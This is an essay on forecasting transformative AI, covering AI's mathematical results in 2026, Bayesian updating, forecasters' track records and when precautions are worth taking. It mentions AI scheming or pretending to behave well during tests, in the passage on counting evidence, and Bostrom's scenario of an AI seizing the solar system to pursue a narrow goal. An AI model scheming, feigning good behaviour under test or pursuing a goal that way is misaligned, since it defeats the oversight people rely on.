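IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Some people had thought that this would require progress towards general intelligence. But Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second and judging them by rules its engineers had tuned for chess. Yudkowsky concludes that people mostly learned about chess, which a machine can play superbly with methods that don't carry over to much else.

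That method wouldn't work for Go, which offers far more possible moves at each turn. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo did it in 2016. It had learned which moves looked promising from records of human games and from playing against itself, and the same kind of learning was useful for many other tasks. Yudkowsky therefore thought AlphaGo showed more about AI than about Go. He also came to think less of the human brain's general ability to learn, since he would have expected that ability to be hard to match at Go.

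His reading could have turned out wrong, but evidence from the next year gave it some support. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. That is more general than Deep Blue, though all three games are board games with perfect information and a clear winner.

Yudkowsky also wrote that people had named Go in advance as something we would see only near the end. A reader asked who had said so, since he remembered only predictions that Go would take more than ten years. Another replied that Go had been on his private list. A prediction like Hut's is about how hard a task is, and doesn't commit anyone to a view of what will follow once a machine can do it.

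### Which problems fell in 2026?

OpenAI's October release is open to the same suspicion, because the company chose what to publish. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no data on which of the roughly 4,000 problems its model couldn't solve. In August, a writer on Understanding AI had guessed that the success rate behind an earlier OpenAI result was at most 1 to 5%, and mentioned that the company had tried and failed to solve the Millennium problems, one of which it solved in September.

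The model's attempts in October were short, with an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution, so its success rate of about one problem in eleven isn't necessarily a sign of cherry-picking. We can't tell how many of the remaining problems it would have solved with longer attempts.

Measuring selection requires a list of problems that AI companies didn't draw up. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, by AI or by people relying heavily on it. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

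These figures fit an older estimate of the normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* puts the half-life of notable conjectures at about 100 years, meaning that mathematicians settle half of any large batch in that time. At that rate they would settle about 21 of 100 problems in 34 years and need about 56 years to settle 32.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This weighs against another suggestion from critics, that AI's success came from searching for counterexamples. A single counterexample can refute a conjecture, and a computer might find one through a long search without understanding much.

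This largely rules out the idea that AI solved a few famous problems that were easier than they looked. The 32 were presumably easier for AI than the 68 that remain, but a method that works on a third of the list isn't a trick for special cases. This result doesn't rule out selection between subjects. If we replace the ten feats in the calculation above with ten fields of work, mathematics may be the field that happened to suit AI best, perhaps because computers can check the answers. This selection effect matters most for forecasting transformative AI.

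### Did people name the Riemann hypothesis in advance?

Yudkowsky tried to answer this problem of selection. He granted that one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier results came from famous problems that turned out to be easier for it, but he thought the Riemann hypothesis was different because, he said, people had long named it as the warning sign.

In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that if one did, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". Häggström, who quotes him, also planned to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander on the language model GPT-2, which he remembered as using the same example. When he checked, he found that the essay used P versus NP instead.

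Other mentions of the Riemann hypothesis don't treat a proof of it as a warning sign. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into a giant computer to do so. A version of this story goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The danger in the story comes from giving a superintelligence a badly limited goal, and any very hard problem could replace the hypothesis. In September 2024 Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve it. He was arguing that the goal was unrealistic, not saying what he would conclude if somebody reached it.

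The mathematician Richard Schwartz of Brown University chose the same milestone as Sutherland but imagined a much more ordinary world around it. In his short story, published in September 2026 and described in Revue21's *Maths et IA*, AI proves the hypothesis in June 2035, last of all the Millennium problems, and an influencer who typed the final prompt admits to understanding none of the proof. The mathematicians have lost their purpose and a vast data centre steams in the heat outside, but the university is still there and a professor still walks home from it.

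People did single out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as exceptionally hard. The mathematician David Hilbert included it in his 1900 list of problems for the new century, and the Clay Institute included it in its own list in 2000, so nobody can have chosen it because AI happened to be good at it. The evidence is thinner for Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that it was the one agreed sign of danger. Sutherland's remark supports that claim, but Alexander used a different problem, Aaronson listed Millennium problems in general, and Yudkowsky gives no count. If there were about three such signs, a match is worth at most 3.7 under the assumptions above, not ten.

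One can still reply that a problem solved sooner than expected was probably easier than expected. Alessandro Maria Masullo's human draft is weak support for this, since by his own account it has a number of problems and is far from ready. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the reply but says that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much more efficient ways to build AI may be too. One solved problem wouldn't justify that inference, since the first problems solved tend to be those whose difficulty was overestimated. Solving a third of the hundred best-known problems makes it more reasonable, because that suggests experts generally overestimate difficulty. But AI researchers are different people judging different problems, so the inference is still weak.

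### What you expect to believe tomorrow

People often say that they will take transformative AI seriously when a certain thing happens. Probability theory limits how they can combine that promise with their present doubts. Yudkowsky derives the limit in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Either the event happens or it doesn't, so a person's credence today must be the average of the credences they would have in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

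P(claim) = P(event) × P(claim given event) + P(no event) × P(claim given no event)

The last term can't be negative, so the first can't be larger than P(claim). Dividing by P(claim given event) gives:

P(event) ≤ P(claim) / P(claim given event)

Suppose someone gives transformative AI by 2050 a 10% chance and would raise that to 60% if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. To be consistent, they can give the proof at most a one-in-six chance (10/60), and that much only if they would drop to 0% without it. If they would still give transformative AI by 2050 a 5% chance without the proof, they can give the proof only a one-in-eleven chance.

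Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2023 essay about the risk of catastrophe from AI that you should never think your credence in something is more than 50% likely to double one day, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold. A person who puts the risk at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. Carlsmith suggests that people who dismiss the risk ask themselves whether they are that sure.

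People who say "wake me up when it happens" can check their current belief without waiting for the event. Suppose that in early November somebody accepted the Metaculus date and gave the Riemann hypothesis an even chance of being resolved by 2035, almost certainly by AI. If seeing that happen would raise their belief in a coming transformative AI to 60%, that belief should already have been at least 30%, which is half of 60%. If it was only 10%, at least one of the three numbers was wrong.

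They might answer that only an early proof would have impressed them. That is consistent, because if they gave a proof in 2026 a 1% chance, jumping to 60% on seeing it accounts for only 0.6 points of their original 10%. But to stay consistent, they would also have had to be largely unmoved by a proof in 2034, and people who say "wake me up" rarely specify a deadline.

Carlsmith noticed the same fault in himself. In April 2023 researchers published a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading it, he felt more inclined to think he lives in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see fairly smart artificial agents in such a setting someday. He already had the information but had not felt its force. He thinks something similar happens when people try a new AI model and become alarmed at abilities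 they already expected it to have.

The rule allows people to expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction. Somebody who gives human-level AI by 2040 an 80% chance, and thinks it would bring a 5% risk of catastrophe, should put the risk of an AI catastrophe by then at 4% (0.8 × 5%). Their estimate has an 80% chance of rising to 5%, if such AI arrives, and a 20% chance of falling to zero, if it doesn't. They can expect to become more worried, but only by one percentage point.

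The same arithmetic applies when nothing happens. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander considers whether Russia would respond to each new type of Western weapon in Ukraine with a nuclear strike. Suppose one theory puts the chance at 2% per weapon, another puts it at zero, and they start with even odds. After three weapons and no strike, the first theory's probability has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%. Anyone who gave AI a small yearly chance of proving a great theorem should likewise have lowered their credence a little after each year without one, but taking every such year as proof that AI was going nowhere was far too large a change.

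### Where the rule stops working

The equation applies only to a person who has already thought of all the possibilities. In 2006 hardly anybody had considered that a program trained to predict the next word might end up proving theorems. People who hadn't considered this couldn't have given it a sensible probability, so they didn't break the rule by changing their belief when they learned of it. This is a fair defence of many people who changed their minds after 2020, but it is weak for anybody who had read the arguments and knew the trends.

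It also assumes that people remember what they used to think. Häggström misremembered Alexander's essay even though it was published, and people can't look up their own unpublished opinions. Someone who believes they always gave this a 30% chance may once have given it 3%.

Finally, people can change their minds by thinking, without any new event. Somebody who works through the inequality and finds that their numbers clash has to change one of them, but the rule doesn't determine which. The man at 10% might conclude that he should have been at 30%, or that a theorem wouldn't take him to 60%. Carlsmith adds that none of this is a reason to keep an old number for the sake of consistency, and that someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should just say "oops".

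### When it is fair to discount a feat

To tell a fair discount, like the one people gave chess after Deep Blue, from an evasion, it helps to write down what each possible method would show. In this invented example, an AI might achieve some feat either by a general method or by a narrow trick:

| What happens | Chance if transformative AI is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
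| AI succeeds by a general method | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| AI succeeds by a narrow trick | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| AI succeeds, method unknown | 50% | 12% | 4.2 |

A person who hears only that AI has succeeded should use a ratio of 4.2. If they then learn that it used a trick, they should lower the ratio to 1, as people did with Deep Blue. But that discount is justified only if they would have raised the ratio to 20 on learning that the method was general. Otherwise, they are counting only the evidence on one side.

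A reason for discounting a milestone also has to describe the method accurately. Stewartson (2026), in *Mathocalypse*, describes the year's proofs as brute force, with swarms of chatbots trying endless combinations of existing mathematics until one passes. Deep Blue did rely on brute force, but the description fits the 2026 results badly. If each step of a proof offered just ten choices, a 100-step proof would have 10^100 possible versions, and no computer could check a noticeable fraction of them. A model that finds proofs in about three hours must therefore be choosing its steps well. The "swarm" part is accurate for Navier–Stokes but not for most of the October release.

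A better reason for a discount is that AI companies can train models on mathematics far more easily than on most work, as people were already saying before November. This lowers the likelihood ratio for theorems, but not to 1, because the models that prove them also write software and hold conversations, whereas Deep Blue only played chess.

Yudkowsky opens his essay on expected evidence with a much older case of counting only one side. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches, described their trials in 1631. A bad life proved the accused guilty, but so did a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof of guilt. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one of each pair of opposite arguments, and might have found it convincing.

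djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply reliably. Anyone who took those failures as evidence that AI can't reason has to count AI's theorems as some evidence that it can. They may weigh the two facts differently, but they can't decide afterwards that mathematics has nothing to do with reasoning. People who fear AI can make the same mistake. If an AI scheming during a test is evidence of danger, then an AI behaving well must be at least slight evidence of safety, even if it might be pretending.

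### Writing the tests down first

A test fixed in advance avoids most of these arguments, and mathematics now has a good one. According to the Bengali-language science magazine Bigganchinta, mathematicians met in London and five other cities in June 2026 and chose 50 unsolved problems for the research group Epoch AI, all with solutions a computer could check. Each problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of such problems comes with its own checking program. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In August, the Understanding AI writer counted three of the 50 as solved, mostly the less interesting ones. By late September, some important problems had been solved, but most of the list was still open.

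Because the list was fixed, everybody can see the failures as well as the successes. But it tests only mathematics, so people who want to know whether AI will transform the world need to choose other events and say how much each would change their belief. The table below is an example for somebody who thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2045. All four tests have a deadline at the end of 2028, and the percentages are invented.

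| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance if the forecast is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't | New credence (happens / doesn't) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's researchers find most of the tests that an AI designs for them useful | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 0.59 | 59% / 20% |
| AI keeps the books of 100 small firms for a year, with nobody correcting it, and auditors find no more errors than in human bookkeeping | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 | 46% / 20% |
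| American output per hour of work grows by more than 5% in both 2027 and 2028 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 | 81% / 28% |
| AI solves another Millennium problem | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 33% / 18% |

If the event happens, the ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. If it doesn't, the ratio is the chance of no event if the forecast is true, divided by the chance of no event if the forecast is false. For the first test, this second ratio is 50% divided by 85%, or 0.59.

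Another great theorem would be the most spectacular event in the table, but it would raise this person's belief the least. After the Riemann proof, they expect more great theorems whether or not the forecast is true, so another would add only about three points, while two years without one would take away twelve. Passing the productivity test would be very strong evidence for the forecast. Failing it would lower their belief by only two points, because they think a pass so soon is unlikely even if the forecast is true.

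If AI passed the first two tests and failed the productivity test, multiplying the three ratios would put the person's belief at 72%. But the two passes are not fully independent, because an AI that is good at designing tests might well be good at bookkeeping for the same reasons. If the second pass added no evidence to the first, the belief would be about 56%, so the right figure is somewhere between the two.

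Someone else might fill in the same table and give the bookkeeping test a 60% chance in both columns, because they think AI could do that job without transforming much. The ratio would then be 1, so they would have no reason to wait for the result. Both people would know in 2026 that they disagree about bookkeeping, and could discuss it then instead of arguing in 2028 about whether the result counts as evidence.

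## How well arguments, trends and waiting have done

People have made dated predictions about AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to check who did well. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, and nobody has shown that it can't, so the main forecast is still unresolved. The record covers smaller claims about when AI would achieve particular feats and how people would build it.

### Predictions from argument

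In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1968. The chess prediction came true 29 years late. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s. That would make the theorem prediction 28 years late, or 58 if only a famous problem counts.

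Simon's best-known prediction, from *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), is that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He was writing about technical capability. In the rarely quoted text that follows, he expected there to be plenty of work, with people keeping their advantage longest in jobs that involve rough, irregular surroundings or dealing with others face to face. He was badly wrong about the machines of 1985 but roughly right about employment. The order in which he expected jobs to be automated looks sensible now that AI proves theorems and robots are only starting to unload dishwashers.

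Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Critics more often cite a 1970 *Life* magazine article that quoted him predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so it is fairer to judge him on the 1967 prediction, which was wrong by decades.

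Quotations like these make the whole field look more reckless than it was. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and many of them thought machines with adult human intelligence were at least fifty years away.

For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever year that was, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. The collection probably leaves out many people who expected AI to take centuries, since they had less reason to publish. But AI Impacts estimates that public predictions are less than a decade earlier than survey answers, so this omission can't explain most of the predictions' error.

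I. J. Good was much better at predicting how advanced AI would be built than when it would arrive. In the paper that introduced the intelligence explosion, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to be massively parallel, would probably use a very large artificial neural network, and would be good with language. This is a fair description of today's models. He also suggested linking the machine's parts with tiny radio transmitters, but nobody builds them that way.

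Yudkowsky was less accurate than Good about how AI would be built. In 2001, when he was about 21, his institute guessed that an AI of its own design would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Ben Garfinkel collected such forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He gives more weight to Yudkowsky's later expectation that a small group might suddenly build a superhuman AI with modest computing power. Companies have instead improved AI in public over many years, at enormous expense.

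Yudkowsky's record on the speed of progress is better. In the winter of 2021–22 he debated it with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, with five of the six problems solved. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, which is weak evidence that Yudkowsky had the better picture of AI.

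### Predictions from trends

METR's projection is the easiest to check. Early in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR put the long-run doubling time at seven months. At that rate the best models would have reached eight hours by November 2026. METR's figure for that month was about forty hours, a level the projection would not have reached until spring 2028.

METR had also noted that progress since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling time nearer four months, which gives a horizon of 38 hours. The six-year trend was better supported but too low by a factor of five, while the recent trend, which rested on a handful of models, was almost exact. Both were too high for the real work of OpenAI's researchers, where the horizon in October was a little over two hours. METR never offered the trends as forecasts of such work, but many readers took them that way.

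The measurements have also changed. When METR re-estimated older models with more tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. This cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% error equals only about five weeks of progress.

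Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to guess which trends will change course. She graded her predictions for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion in December 2025, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects the survey gave her too low a starting figure, which would account for part of the error.

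Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. November's figure is right at that upper mark. She also listed things AI wouldn't manage by then, and was about 80% confident in each. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics journal could publish, and she was almost certainly wrong about that. Another was organising a wedding for 100 guests.

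### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, though they thought events would probably go somewhat more slowly. The scenario includes dozens of checkable claims. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, whose *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group reviewed the scenario again that August.

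| Prediction in the scenario | Outcome, as the authors graded it |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
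| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |

Outsiders graded some of the same facts differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* puts the software score at 82% in September 2025 and treats the prediction as remarkably close. The grades differ because Anthropic publishes one score for a single attempt and a higher one for a system that makes several attempts and picks the best. The grade for time horizons also depends on which curve is used, because the original AI 2027 chart contained an error. METR's measurements rose at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of a central curve from the model behind it.

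Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, pointed out a much worse grade for AI's speed-up of AI research, which the scenario depends on. The authors scored progress there at 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025, and that the speed-up had been growing about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

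In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of overall progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Its largest error was expecting many more people to name AI as an important issue, when the poll it had chosen showed no change. The project thought the poll might be a poor measure, since AI clearly seemed more prominent than a year before.

### Revising the date in both directions

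The same group has published its changes of mind, which few forecasters do. One milestone it tracks is the "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Over 2025 the group's dates for this milestone moved later, and at the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

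By April those dates had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) based the change partly on measurements, such as a faster time-horizon trend. But he had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A forecast that looks like an extrapolation can therefore change a lot because of one person's judgement.

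In August the group estimated the date in three ways: from time horizons, from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. The similar results gave Kokotajlo some confidence. But the same few people had chosen the uncertain inputs to all three methods, and they admitted they might unconsciously have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. In the same update, Lifland was glad he hadn't trusted the model behind *AI 2027*. The model's estimate for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030.

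Three months later he changed his mind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human research teams would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. If that is right, the model he had distrusted predicted too late a date.

The reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. If METR is right, AI's speed-up of research, the measure graded worst in February, is now five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected this, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's range also starts at 1.3, and at that low end the five-month lead could vanish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)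 reports that METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast by comparison.

Honest forecasters should sometimes revise in both directions, but Lifland's median date for an automated coder moved by a year and a half in about three months. A change that large suggests that any one of the group's dates is accurate to within a few years at best.

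### How forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also produced the extinction estimates, offers the best direct comparison of methods. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three other tests of AI, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to what happened and the experts gave 24.6%.

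The same people were too optimistic about green energy, so this wasn't a general failure to believe in technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate. It did slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend. This is good evidence for Schubert's position over horizons of two or three years. It is much weaker evidence over decades, and it doesn't show what level a trend has to reach before society changes.

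Forecasters on Metaculus did worse on mathematics, where there was no obvious trend to extend. A page for the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) also listed a November 2025 forecast of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi notes that this forecast had moved to 2035 by the week before the proof. It had shifted more than two decades earlier in a year and was still nine years too late.

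Another series of forecasts also moved in the wrong direction. In January 2025, Metaculus (2024) users expected an AI working independently to settle a Millennium problem by December 2033. By June 2026 their forecast had slipped to December 2035, and the probability they gave to it happening before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 27%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than three months later. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but that hardly explains the whole nine-year gap between the announcement and the forecast date.

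These groups were small, with 14 to 21 forecasters on each question, but isinlor's question drew 230. Those 230 gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, which looks good now. In February 2026, traders on a tiny play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave about a 25% chance to a proof, most of it to one by people and AI working together. Alpöge describes his own proof as roughly that kind of collaboration.

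Pessimistic forecasts about AI were sometimes right. When clearthis and Caracoa asked on Metaculus, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025?*, 73 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and no AI system solved one by then.

### Sceptics' predictions

Most sceptics haven't made dated predictions, so their record is hard to score. Alexander lists doubts Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, though as an opponent he had reason to choose the worst. In 2023 Pinker said that AI couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Models soon got such questions right, and on METR's measure they have improved exponentially since. But Pinker gave no deadline or measure, so he could say that he meant something else.

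Gary Marcus has been more specific. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would fail at least three of five tests in 2029:

- follow a film and explain who did what and why;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check.

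AI has come closest on the last of these, since GPT-6 Astra put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours. But Marcus's test covers any proof, and soon after OpenAI's October release, fewer than half of the main results had a Lean version. Nobody has shown a robot cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen. With three years left, Marcus could still win, though he has probably lost the part of the bet that many mathematicians would have thought safest.

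He predicted the year ahead well, but was a poor guide to what was possible within four years. In March 2024 he expected the year to bring several models at about GPT-4's level but no great leap beyond them, along with price wars, modest profits and no solution to AI making things up. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the rest was broadly right.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would never do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the error comes from chance and people are already near the limit. This prediction could soon prove wrong, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls it a great test case. At the time, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

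Bots took the top two places in a forecasting contest, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied. About a year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would stop improving at about the professionals' level, while people who trust trends expect it to keep improving. Another year of contests should clearly favour one side.

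### What waiting costs and saves

People who wait for events make few forecasts, but they can be judged by what they believed while waiting. They were right to ignore the forecasts of Simon in 1965 and Yudkowsky's institute in 2001. Someone convinced by Good's paper would have believed its forecast sixty years before the proofs of 2026, but Good's deadline passed 26 years before those proofs. Someone convinced by METR's first paper, in March 2025, was only a year and a half ahead of someone convinced by the Navier–Stokes proof.

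Waiting looks best when judged by how often it was right. A person who had said every January since 1959 that AI wouldn't settle a famous open problem that year would have been right 67 times out of 68. That record shows almost nothing about skill, because the one miss was in the only year that mattered. Similarly, the rule that nothing will change did well in the 2022 tournament because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it failed on the Olympiad.

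Aaronson's estimate of centuries or millennia was off by much more than Metaculus's nine years, but it would have scored perfectly in each of the next seventeen years.

### Why track records can mislead

People remember striking successes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander recalls that in 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026, and that a reader who missed the date could take it for a rather garbled history. The scenario was a real achievement, though it overestimated AI propaganda, and Alexander co-wrote its sequel. But if 100 people had each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, five or six of them would have got at least eight right, and people would now be rereading their predictions.

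The solution is to grade every forecast, as the annual State of AI Report does. Of its 69 forecasts since 2018, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. This record doesn't show how good the forecasters were, because they gave no probabilities, and a 48% success rate would be excellent for unlikely events but poor for near-certain ones.

Few questions have resolved, and those that have are not independent. The tournament's four AI questions all depended on whether language models would improve quickly, so a person who happened to be optimistic about that would have done well on all four. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of extinction, so that accuracy is not yet a guide to whose long-term fears to share.

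Forecasts on public sites also become outdated. Suppose twelve of twenty people answered 2050 a year ago and never came back, while the other eight have since moved to 2030. The median is still 2050. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving recent answers more weight, but a question with twenty forecasters may have hardly any recent answers. The 2035 date for the Riemann hypothesis may have lagged for this reason.

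Finally, someone can correctly predict what AI will be able to do but be wrong about the effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading some kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and decide which scans to order, and demand for radiologists grew. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

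## Whether action can wait for belief

A hospital that took Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would now be short of them. Acting on a forecast can do harm, but so can waiting until everybody agrees with it. How sure people need to be before they act depends on the action's drawbacks and benefits. They may need to be far surer to accept the forecast as true.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

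Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a share r of a possible loss L. If the loss has probability p, the precaution saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth taking when:

p > C / (r × L)

A precaution that costs 1 and removes 30% of a loss of 100 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1/30, or about 3%. If the government does not start until companies have built the dangerous systems, and the same precaution then removes only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 1/5, or 20%.

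Here p is the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability of transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. If one in five such transformations would go badly without preparation, the chance of the loss is 7%. That is too low to count as settled belief, but it justifies the early precaution, though not the late one. On the same assumption, someone who gives the transformation only a 5% chance would put the loss at 1% and have no reason to take either precaution.

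Most people are more cautious than this in private life. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down each year, the average annual loss is $100. Many owners would pay an insurer $200 a year, because losing the house would ruin them. Anyone equally cautious about larger disasters will act below the threshold.

Delay can also remove the case for acting altogether. If r fell below 1% in this example, the precaution would cost more than it saved even if the loss were certain. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by November some people in AI safety had given up hope of a policy solution, and calls this defeatist and premature. Someone who thinks r is zero will do nothing, just like someone who thinks p is zero.

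### Believing truths and avoiding errors

Accepting a forecast has a threshold too, but it depends on how much a person minds being wrong. The American philosopher William James wrote *The Will to Believe* (1896) in reply to the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James pointed out that people who want knowledge have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. A person could achieve the first by believing everything or the second by believing nothing, and James thought temperament largely decides how people weigh the two. He thought Clifford's rule came from a horror of being duped, and compared it to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets wounded.

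Philosophers call the risk of accepting a falsehood or failing to accept a truth epistemic risk. Suppose someone counts accepting a truth as a gain of T, accepting a falsehood as a loss of E, and suspending judgement as zero. Accepting a claim is worthwhile when its probability is above E/(E + T). The threshold is 50% for someone who weighs the two equally, 90% for someone who minds an error nine times as much as they value a truth, and 33% for someone who values a truth twice as much as they mind an error. If all three think there is a 35% chance that transformative AI is coming, only the last will accept that it is.

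Tolerance for error also separates strong from weak members in both of Fisher and Severini's camps. Their strong skeptics include the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. But differences in tolerance can't explain the whole dispute, because people also disagree about how likely transformative AI is.

James was defending religious faith, and he limited his argument to choices that evidence can't settle and nobody can put off. In such cases, he said, refusing to choose has the same practical effect as not believing. With AI, that is true only of people who won't act until they accept the forecast. Anyone who uses the rule for precautions can act on a 7% chance while still suspending judgement.

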